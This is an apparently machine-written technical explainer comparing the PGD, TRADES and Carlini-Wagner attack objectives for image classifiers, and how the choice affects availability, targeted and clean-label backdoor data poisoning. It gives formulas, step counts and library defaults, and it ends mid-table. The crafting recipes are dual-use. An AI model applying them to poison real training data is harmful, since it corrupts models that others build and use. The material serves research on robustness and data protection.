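# PGD, TRADES and Carlini-Wagner objectives for crafting adversarial perturbations, and how much the choice matters for data poisoning

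## Adversarial perturbations, data poisoning and two meanings of attack success

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter a machine-learning model's output. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the change is usually too faint for a person to notice but can change a network's label for a photograph of a dog from "dog" to "cat". Three standard ways to compute perturbations are projected gradient descent (PGD), the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the inner step of a training method called TRADES. They differ mainly in the quantity they optimise.

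Data poisoning means altering training data to change the behaviour of models later trained on it. Research on adversarial perturbations and research on data poisoning were largely separate until researchers combined them by computing adversarial perturbations for a set of training images, leaving the labels unchanged, and releasing the result as training data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang et al., 2021) found that classifiers trained on such images fail on ordinary ones. Poisoning data this way requires choosing a method for computing the perturbations, and it is not obvious whether the choice matters.

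### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an input $x$, here an image written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, into $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, known as logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy $\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class $y$.

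Suppose a picture of a dog produces logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.17. If a perturbation moves the logits to 2, 3 and 1, the probability of dog falls to 0.24, the predicted label becomes cat, and the loss rises to 1.41.

To find a perturbation that does this, an attacker uses backpropagation, as in training. During training, backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every network parameter, and the optimiser shifts the parameters to reduce the loss. The attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, which has one entry per pixel value. The sign of an entry shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss, and its size shows how fast the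 loss changes, at least for small changes to the pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an early attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes these signs once and uses them to shift every pixel by the same amount. Later attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

Without a limit on the perturbation $\delta$, an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat. Attacks therefore keep the size of $\delta$, measured by some norm, within a limit $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the summed squares. Turning one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off has size 1 under both. A shift of 8/255 in every value of a 32-by-32 colour image has an $\ell_\infty$ size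 of only 0.03 but an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, because 3,072 small changes add up. Of these two changes, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows only the shift, and an $\ell_2$ limit of 1 allows only the single-pixel change. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm measures human perception perfectly. Work on poisoning mostly uses an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

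### Attacks on a trained model and attacks on its training data

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a model that is already trained. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples.

The poisoner has a harder prediction problem because the network under attack does not exist yet. In the threat model of Fowl and colleagues, the poisoner can perturb the training images but does not know the architecture, starting weights or training routine that another party will use to train a new network from scratch. The crafting model is the network whose gradients the poisoner uses to compute the perturbations, and the victim model is the network the other party later trains on the perturbed images. The labels still look correct to a human, which is what the literature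 means by "clean-label".

Training on poisoned data can resemble adversarial training, the standard defence against evasion, because both train a network on perturbed images with their original labels. Adversarial training updates the perturbations as the network learns, so the network must classify a whole neighbourhood of each image correctly. A poisoned dataset contains one fixed perturbation per image, so the victim model only has to fit those particular perturbed images.

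Attack success has two meanings because two networks are involved. Test-time success is how often a perturbed input fools an already trained model, and an attacker with access to that model can measure it in seconds. Poisoning success is how far training on the poisons produces the intended failure in the victim model, so measuring it requires training a victim model.

A perturbation can fool a trained model at test time and still fail as poison. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) added PGD perturbations to every training image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, and reported that networks trained on them still learned well when each image had its own perturbation. Fowl and colleagues used PGD on the same dataset, with the same 8/255 limit and the same type of crafting model, a ResNet-18, and got the opposite result. Huang and colleagues took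 20 gradient steps, while Fowl and colleagues took 250 and applied random crops and similar augmentations during crafting. Either recipe should fool an undefended crafting model on nearly every image, so test-time success rates would have been little help in predicting the disagreement.

### What counts as success for each kind of poisoning

Availability poisoning aims to lower a model's accuracy on all clean test data, so its success is measured by the victim model's accuracy on an unperturbed test set.

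Targeted poisoning aims at one or a few chosen test images. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, give the example of a luggage scanner that works normally except that it passes one particular bag as safe. The attacker usually alters less than 1% of the training set and succeeds if the victim model gives the chosen image the chosen wrong label while keeping its general accuracy.

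A clean-label backdoor attack teaches a model to associate a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, with a wrong answer. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) perturbs correctly labelled images of the target class to make them hard to classify, then adds the trigger so that the model relies on it instead. The paper's attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the victim model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present.

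Test-time poisoning exploits models that keep updating their weights while in use. The attacker submits perturbed inputs, the model adapts to them, and its answers to other users get worse. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the error rate on other users' clean inputs. Because of its name, test-time poisoning can be confused with evasion, where the attacker makes the model fail on the perturbed input itself.

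Whether a high or low number means success depends on the measure. Availability poisoning is easy to misread because lower victim accuracy means a more successful attack. A poison that leaves the victim model with 6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is stronger than one that leaves it with 20%. Guessing would score 10%, so a model that scores 6% has learned something systematically wrong. For a targeted attack or a backdoor, the same 6% would be a failure, since both rely on a victim model that appears to work normally. NIST points out that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches availability attacks because they lower accuracy. The monitoring has to use clean data, since victim models fit the poisons almost perfectly and their training accuracy looks excellent.

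When the poisoner controls only part of the training set, the victim model can learn from the clean remainder, and its accuracy may stay high regardless of the poisons. Fowl and colleagues count poisons as effective in that case if adding them improves accuracy little or not at all over training on the clean remainder alone.

Many people who work on availability poisoning think low accuracy is also the socially desirable outcome. They imagine a data owner who perturbs pictures before posting them, so that anyone who scrapes and trains on them without permission gets a useless model. Huang and colleagues coined "unlearnable examples" for such data, and Fowl and colleagues suggest that social media companies could treat their users' photographs this way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, swap the usual names and call the owner the protector and the scraper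 the adversary. The mathematics is the same under either naming, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* that the technique could also serve anti-competitive or malicious ends.

Zhang and colleagues find little evidence of how well the protection works outside controlled benchmarks, and most of the tests they survey use an adversary who barely tries to remove it. Fawkes, a tool that perturbs face photographs to defeat facial recognition, is a discouraging precedent. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) reports that later work found Fawkes ineffective against real-world systems.

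### The two-level problem and its one-level replacement

Availability poisoning has an exact mathematical statement. Let $F(x;\theta)$ be a network with parameters $\theta$, let $(x_i, y_i)$ be the training images and labels, let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of clean data, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of perturbations within the limit. The poisoner wants to solve

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

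The constraint on the right represents the victim's training run, which finds the parameters that best fit the perturbed images. The expression on the left measures how the resulting network performs on clean data, and the poisoner chooses the perturbations that make this performance as bad as possible. The problem is called "two-level" (or "bilevel") because one optimisation problem is nested inside another.

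For simple models the inner problem has an exact solution that the poisoner can use, as early attacks on support vector machines, a classical type of classifier, did. Deep networks have no such solution, because their parameters result from many thousands of small gradient steps, each of which depends on the perturbations and on all the earlier steps. To calculate how changing one pixel would affect the final network, the poisoner has to run the whole training process, record it, and backpropagate through every step. This gives the gradient for only one update of the perturbations, after which the network is out of date and the process has to be repeated.

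MetaPoison, a targeted attack from 2020, saves computation by backpropagating through only two training steps at a time, but it still needs a lot of compute because it averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues calculated that the attack takes roughly 8,900 epochs on CIFAR-10, where one epoch is one ordinary training pass over the dataset. They counted three passes over the data, doubled that for the backpropagation, multiplied by 60 updates and 24 networks, and added pretraining.

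Another route skips the training history and asks how the best-fitting parameters would shift if the data changed slightly. The implicit function theorem answers this with the formula

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the victim's training loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. For a ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, $H$ has more than $10^{14}$ entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, which network training rarely does. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, make the calculation cheaper by approximating $H$ one layer at a time, but every update of the outer problem, here the choice of perturbations, still needs a new product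 with the approximate inverse. For deep networks the two-level problem still has only approximate solutions.

Fowl and colleagues sidestep it. They train one crafting model on clean data, freeze its parameters at $\theta^*$, and solve

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i)$$

The inner training run is no longer needed, and because $\theta^*$ no longer depends on the perturbations, the sum splits into a separate problem for each image, which is to find the small change that most raises the loss of this fixed network. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) also points out that this is an ordinary test-time attack. Any existing attack code can therefore be used, and a company can perturb images one by one as users upload them. Turner and colleagues had already used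 PGD on a fixed classifier in the same way to prepare images for their backdoors. Fowl and colleagues add a class-targeted variant, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising it for the true one. All images of a given class are assigned the same wrong class.

Solving the replacement problem takes less computation but does not guarantee a solution to the original. The original problem concerns the loss of a newly trained network on clean images, whereas the replacement concerns the loss of an old network on perturbed ones, and raising the second need not raise the first. The victim model also trains on the perturbed images and drives their loss back down, so any lasting damage has to come from what it learns during training. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that a high loss is not even necessary. They compute perturbations that make the loss as small as possible,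 updating their crafting model as they go, and these perturbations also poison victim models.

The two-level problem maximises the poisoner's actual goal. The replacement maximises a stand-in for that goal, cross-entropy on the crafting model, so the attack objective becomes a choice. Other stand-ins are equally justified in theory, including the divergence between predictions that TRADES uses and the gap between logits that Carlini and Wagner use. Fowl and colleagues adopted PGD because it was already the standard way to make adversarial examples, a status it had earned through attacks on trained models.

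## How PGD, TRADES and Carlini-Wagner define their objectives

An attack on a fixed network combines a loss, a constraint and an optimiser. The loss measures how far a perturbed image has moved the network's output, the constraint sets a limit $\epsilon$ on how much the image may change, and the optimiser searches for the allowed change with the best loss value. An attacker can replace either the loss or the optimiser and leave the rest of the attack the same.

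The names PGD, TRADES and Carlini-Wagner refer to different parts of an attack. PGD is an optimiser that keeps the perturbation within a fixed limit. TRADES is a method for training robust networks that includes a step running PGD on an unusual loss. Carlini-Wagner was originally a complete attack, with its own loss, treatment of distance and optimiser, but in later work the name often refers to the loss alone. An experiment that compares "PGD" with "Carlini-Wagner" may therefore be comparing losses, optimisers, distance rules or all three.

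### PGD

The standard form of PGD comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wanted to train robust networks. They look for parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta),y)\Big]$$

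The outer minimisation is adversarial training, and the inner maximisation is the attack that Fowl and colleagues run on a frozen network.

PGD solves the inner problem approximately. It starts from a random point within the limit, adding to each pixel value a number $u$ drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. It then repeats one update a set number of times:

$$x^{(0)}=x+u,\qquad x^{(s+1)}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(s)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(F(x^{(s)};\theta^*),y)\big)\Big)$$

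Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the limit to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the projection clips each pixel value separately. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on the 256-level scale, the limit is 8 levels, the step size is 2, and the random start puts the pixel at 105. If each gradient step increases the brightness, the pixel moves to 107, then to 109, which the projection clips to 108. It stays there until the gradient changes sign. A second clip keeps every value within the valid image range.

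Using only the sign of the gradient gives the best small step under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. To a first approximation, a step $d$ changes the loss by $\sum_j g_j d_j$, where $g$ is the input gradient. If no entry of $d$ can exceed $\alpha$ in size, each term is largest when $d_j = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)$. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the best step is the gradient itself, rescaled to length $\alpha$. According to Mądry and colleagues, using signs also makes the step size easier to choose.

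The word "descent" is confusing, since the attack climbs. The name makes sense if one thinks of PGD as descending on the negative of the loss. The targeted version does descend. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, write it with a minus sign and a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$x^{(s+1)}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(s)}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(F(x^{(s)};\theta^*),t)\big)\Big)$$

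Untargeted PGD lowers the probability of the correct class, say "dog", without specifying which other class should gain it. Targeted PGD raises the probability of one chosen class, say "cat". Fowl and colleagues use the targeted update to craft their class-targeted poisons.

For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues use a limit of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they use a limit of 8 levels and steps of 2 levels, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. Seven steps can move a pixel 14 levels, almost the full 16-level range the limit allows.

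Because PGD runs for a fixed number of steps, it also keeps raising the loss after the network first misclassifies the image, which tends to make the wrong answer more confident. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a version that produces milder examples for adversarial training. It checks the prediction at every step and stops a chosen number of steps after the prediction becomes wrong. If that number is zero, the search ends as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary. Two perturbations made with PGD and the same loss can therefore differ considerably in strength, depending on when the search stops.

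PGD's random start also makes its perturbations vary between runs. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, but the perturbations lay about as far apart as random points within the limit, at angles close to 90 degrees. For someone attacking a trained model, one run therefore does about as well as another. A poisoner has more reason to care about the variation, because the victim model learns from the perturbations and not from the loss used to produce them. A fair comparison of two losses therefore has to account for how much the results vary between runs with the same loss.

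The PGD update works with any loss $\mathcal{L}$ that has a usable gradient, not only cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues also run PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) lists cross-entropy as the most common of several choices. It also describes Auto-PGD, a later optimiser that needs less tuning and accepts different losses. Authors who write "PGD" without naming a loss almost always mean PGD with cross-entropy.

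### TRADES and its inner step

TRADES is a defence. The name is a loose acronym for "tradeoff-inspired adversarial defense via surrogate-loss minimization", and the trade-off is between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on perturbed ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin by splitting a network's error under attack into two parts:

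$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, so some allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

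Measuring natural error requires the true labels. To bound the boundary error, it is enough to ask whether the prediction can change within the limit, whatever the correct answer is. Zhang, Xing and colleagues prove their bound for two classes and extend the method to many classes as a heuristic. In the notation that later authors use, the training loss is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

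where $p(x)$ is the network's full list of class probabilities for $x$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The TRADES training loss has two terms. The first is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalises the network if any allowed perturbation changes its prediction much. The KL divergence between the network's predicted class distributions for the clean and perturbed images measures this change. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

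The weight $\beta$, written as $1/\lambda$ in the original paper, balances the two terms. When Zhang, Xing and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack rose from about 27% to 51%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 91% to 82%. They use weights of 1 and 6 in their main experiments. Others, including Su, Zhang and colleagues, also use 6.

A poisoner with a frozen crafting model needs only the inner maximisation. The clean cross-entropy term does not contain $x'$, and multiplying the KL term by a positive constant does not change which $x'$ maximises it. So $\beta$ affects the perturbations only if the crafting model was trained with TRADES, through its influence on the model's weights.

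The inner step is PGD with a different loss and a different start:

$$x^{(0)}=x+0.001\,\xi,\quad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),\qquad x^{(s+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(s)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(s)}}\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x^{(s)}))\big)\Big)$$

The noise $\xi$ is Gaussian and drawn independently for each pixel value. PGD cannot start from the clean image, because the two predictions are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is zero, and PGD would never move. Noise of size 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, which is negligible as a perturbation but enough to produce a nonzero gradient. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Xing and colleagues then take 10 steps of 0.007 within a limit of 0.031, or roughly 2 brightness levels per step within a limit of 8. The uniform start of ordinary PGD would also work, so the KL objective does not require the smaller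 start that TRADES uses by convention.

The original algorithm maximises the cross-entropy between the clean and perturbed predictions, $-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x')$, whereas later descriptions use the KL divergence. The two differ by the entropy of the clean prediction, which is constant while the perturbation is optimised, so both have the same gradient and produce the same perturbations.

#### No true label

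The KL objective compares the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images and does not use the true label $y$. It therefore behaves differently from cross-entropy when the network misclassifies the clean image. If the network classifies a dog as a cat, PGD with cross-entropy and the label "dog" pushes the prediction further from "dog", while the KL objective pushes it away from "cat" and might even correct it. A crafting model usually classifies nearly all of its own training images correctly, so this difference rarely arises when crafting poisons.

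A loss that doesn't need labels can also be computed on unlabelled data, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues point out. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) applies the TRADES divergence to unlabelled images during training. In principle, a data owner with a trained crafting model could perturb unlabelled photographs in the same way.

The KL objective has no targeted form of its own. The obvious way to make one is to replace the clean prediction with a distribution that puts all its probability on a chosen class $t$, and then minimise the divergence. The only term left in the sum is $-\log p_t(x')$, which is the cross-entropy that targeted PGD minimises, so a class-targeted poison made with this version of the KL objective would be a PGD poison.

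#### The order of the arguments

KL divergence is not symmetric, and papers differ in the order of its arguments. Zhang, Xing and colleagues put the clean prediction first and say that the two can be swapped. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* puts the perturbed prediction first. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, use both orders in a single appendix.

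The dog picture with logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse shows what the order does. Compare one perturbation that moves these logits to 2, 3 and 1, so that cat wins, with another that moves them to 2, 1 and 3, so that horse wins. Both leave dog with a probability of 0.24, and cross-entropy gives both the same score, 1.41. The KL divergences differ:

| Order of arguments | Cat wins | Horse wins |
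|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction first | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Perturbed prediction first | 0.94 | 1.51 |

Both orders favour horse, which had a lower probability in the clean prediction, but the order with the perturbed prediction first favours it much more strongly. That order gives a high score for moving probability onto a class that had almost none in the clean prediction.

Some of the disagreement may be only notation. PyTorch's KL function takes the perturbed log-probabilities as its first argument and the clean probabilities as its second, but it computes KL(clean ‖ perturbed). A formula that copies the argument order from the code will therefore appear to reverse the objective. The code is more reliable than the formula for determining which objective an experiment used.

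### The original Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation. Writing $C(x)$ for the label that the network gives to $x$, and $t$ for the label the attacker wants, they start from

$$\min_\delta\;\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The Carlini-Wagner problem has no $\epsilon$, and the attack is targeted. Carlini and Wagner leave untargeted attacks aside because one can run the targeted attack for every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input.

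Gradient methods cannot handle the condition $C(x+\delta)=t$ directly, because a label changes abruptly and gives no gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a smooth function $f$ that is zero or less exactly when the network outputs $t$, and add $f$ to the distance as a penalty:

$$\min_\delta\;\|\delta\|+c\,f(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight of the label term relative to the distance term. If $c$ is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective. If it is too large, the search crosses the decision boundary too quickly and ends with a larger change than necessary. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but with larger perturbations.

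Many functions meet the requirement on $f$. Carlini and Wagner tried seven and chose the gap between the best competing logit and the target's logit. Cross-entropy also reached the target every time on MNIST, but for randomly chosen targets it needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit gap. They argue that the gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the clean image and much larger near the boundary, so no single value of $c$ balances the label and the distance throughout the search. PGD has no distance term, so this argument against cross-entropy doesn't apply to it.

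The same comparison included a version of the gap computed from probabilities. When Carlini and Wagner paired each version with the technique they finally adopted for keeping pixels valid, the probability version reached randomly chosen targets 44% of the time and the logit version 100%. Later papers sometimes use the same symbol for logits and probabilities, which hides a distinction that had a large effect here.

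#### The confidence parameter

The final version of the loss adds the confidence parameter $\kappa$:

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa=0$, the loss reaches its minimum of zero when the target class's logit equals the largest of the other logits. From then on, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, the attack only reduces the distance to the original image. If the perturbation shrinks so much that the target's logit falls below another, the loss becomes positive again and counteracts the shrinking, so the search settles close to the decision boundary.

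A larger $\kappa$ moves that resting point deeper into the target class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes $\kappa$ as the attacker's minimum desired confidence margin. With $\kappa=5$, the loss stops decreasing once the target's logit exceeds every other logit by 5. Carlini and Wagner use $\kappa=0$ for their main results and high-confidence examples when they want perturbations made on one network to fool another. A poisoner's perturbations also have to work on a second network, but that network will have been trained on them.

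#### Valid pixels and the search for c

A perturbed image must keep every value between 0 and 1. Instead of clipping after each step, Carlini and Wagner introduce a new variable $w$ for each pixel value and optimise that:

$$x+\delta=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big)$$

The function $\tanh$ always lies between $-1$ and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. When $w=0$ the pixel value is 0.5, and very large positive or negative values of $w$ bring it close to white or black. The optimiser can move $w$ freely without ever producing an invalid image. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the whole attack becomes

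$$\min_w\;\Big\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)-x\Big\|_2^2+c\,f\Big(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\Big)$$

Carlini and Wagner solve this with Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes. They found that plain gradient descent gave equally good results but more slowly. Their paper uses the term "projected gradient descent" only for a method they rejected, which keeps pixel values valid by clipping them to between 0 and 1. That method does not limit the perturbation to $\epsilon$.

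The best $c$ differs from image to image, so an outer loop uses a modified binary search to find the smallest value that works, lowering $c$ after a success and raising it after a failure. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ per image with 10,000 Adam steps for each, or 200,000 gradient computations. Fowl and colleagues use 250 steps per image. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's settings would require 10 billion gradient computations, and Fowl and colleagues' would require 12.5 million. Adam usually came within 5% of the optimum in its first 1,000 steps, but stopping there would still take about 80 times as many gradient computations as Fowl and colleagues' recipe.

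For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Carlini and Wagner use a separate procedure that penalises every pixel change above a threshold $\tau$. They start with $\tau=1$, lower it by 10% whenever all changes fall below it, and stop when the search can no longer keep them there. Penalising only the largest change does not work, because the gradient then acts on one pixel at a time. As the change to that pixel shrinks, another becomes the largest, and the search oscillates between them.

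#### What the original attack would mean for a poisoner

This process produces very small perturbations. On the CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, the $\ell_2$ version reached a randomly chosen class every time, with an average perturbation of $\ell_2$ norm 0.33. That is about a fifth of 1.74, the largest $\ell_2$ norm that an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, 0.33 is about one and a half brightness levels per value. Saving an ordinary image file rounds each value to a whole level, which can therefore undo the attack. When this happens, Carlini and Wagner repair the image by adjusting one pixel at a time.

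The smallest successful change is the right thing to look for when measuring how fragile a network is. But a poisoner who has set a limit of 8/255 has no obvious reason to leave most of it unused. If poisons from the original Carlini-Wagner attack turned out weaker than PGD poisons, their smaller perturbations could explain the result even if the choice of loss had no effect.

### Running PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss

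In most comparisons with PGD under a fixed limit, "CW" means something simpler. The experimenter takes the Carlini-Wagner loss, discards the distance term, the $\tanh$ variable, Adam and the search over $c$, and runs PGD. In untargeted form, the quantity to maximise is the gap between the best wrong logit and the true-class logit:

$$m(x')=\max_{i\ne y}z_i(x')-z_y(x')$$

This is the margin objective. It is $2-4=-2$ for the clean dog picture and $3-2=1$ for either perturbed version, whether cat or horse scores highest. The margin is negative when the network classifies the picture correctly and positive when it doesn't. With a confidence parameter $\kappa$, PGD maximises $\min(m(x'),\kappa)$, which is the untargeted Carlini-Wagner loss with its sign reversed.

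Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss in 2017, soon after the attack appeared, and labelled the result "CW", or "CW+" when they set $\kappa$ to 50. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report results for "C&W$_\infty$", which they define as an $\ell_\infty$ version optimised by 30 steps of PGD. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) gives the original penalised problem but uses PGD on the loss in its experiments. Gao and colleagues give pseudocode for PGD and for "CW" in which only the loss differs. The clearest label is "PGDCW", from *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022).

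This version is more useful for judging whether the objective matters, because it changes only the loss. However, a reader who sees only "CW" in a results table cannot tell which attack produced the number.

Reported accuracy under Carlini-Wagner can differ widely between papers. Zhang, Xing and colleagues report that their TRADES network with a weight of 6 keeps 81.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a "C&W" attack with a perturbation limit of 0.031. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report 54.47% for a TRADES network with the same weight and architecture under their PGD version of the attack. Both papers list 56.61% for 20-step PGD with cross-entropy, so Carlini-Wagner appears far weaker than PGD in the first paper and slightly stronger in the second. The two groups may not have attacked the same copy of the network, but the 27-point difference most likely comes from the attack.

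#### When the margin objective stops

The value of $\kappa$ matters under PGD because it can stop the attack early. If $\kappa=0$, then $\min(m,0)$ equals zero as soon as the network misclassifies the image. The gradient then vanishes, and PGD stops changing the image however many steps remain. The image ends up just past the decision boundary, much as it would with the early-stopping version of PGD that Zhang, Xu and colleagues designed to be gentler. The original Carlini-Wagner attack would go on to shrink the perturbation through its distance term. PGD has no such term, so the perturbation is neither as small nor as damaging as it could be.

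With $\kappa=50$, the logit gap rarely reaches the cap. Two logits can differ by 50 only if the absolute values of all the logits sum to at least 50, and Carlini and Wagner measured an average sum of 5.8 on an ordinary network. PGD therefore keeps widening the gap until its last step.

Gao and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 50 as well, but their formula subtracts it from the margin and has no cap:

$$\ell_{CW}=-z_y(x')+\max_{i\ne y}z_i(x')-\kappa$$

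Subtracting a constant does not change the gradient, so $\kappa$ has no effect in this formula. In practice the result should be close to that of a cap at 50. Two papers with the same margin formula can still produce very different perturbations if only one caps the margin at zero. Reporting a poisoning experiment as "CW" without giving $\kappa$ omits the setting that determines how far the perturbations go.

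Some later attacks modify the margin because its size depends on the scale of a network's logits. That scale varies between networks and is a poor indicator of their accuracy. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* describes a variant, the difference of logits ratio, which does not change when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by the same amount. PGD can optimise this loss too.

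#### Default settings in attack libraries

Anyone who calls the attacks from a library can mix up these differences without noticing. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) describes a library that includes all three, as PGD, TPGD (the inner step of TRADES) and CW. In one set of example calls, PGD takes 2 steps of 4/255 with no random start, TPGD takes 7 steps of 2/255 from the tiny Gaussian start, and CW takes 100 Adam steps with $\kappa=0$ and a fixed $c$ of 1. The library's CW keeps the $\tanh$ variable and the distance penalty of the original attack but drops the search over $c$, and it has no setting for $\epsilon$.

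If someone poisoned a dataset three times with these example settings and the victim models differed, the difference could come from the loss, the number of steps, the starting point or the size of the perturbations. To isolate the effect of the loss, an experimenter has to change only the loss and run PGD with the same perturbation limit, starting point, step size and number of steps each time. The starting point should be random, because otherwise PGD cannot move away from the clean image under the KL objective.

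The main versions compare as follows:

| Method | Loss | True label | Constraint | Optimiser | Stopping behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | Minus the log of the true class's probability, maximised | Yes; the targeted form uses a chosen wrong label instead | Fixed limit $\epsilon$ | Sign steps and projection, usually from a uniform random start | Fixed number of steps; keeps raising the loss after the prediction turns wrong |
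| Inner step of TRADES | KL divergence between clean and perturbed predictions, maximised | No; uses the network's own clean prediction | Fixed limit $\epsilon$ | Sign steps and projection from a tiny Gaussian start | Fixed number of steps; keeps increasing the divergence |
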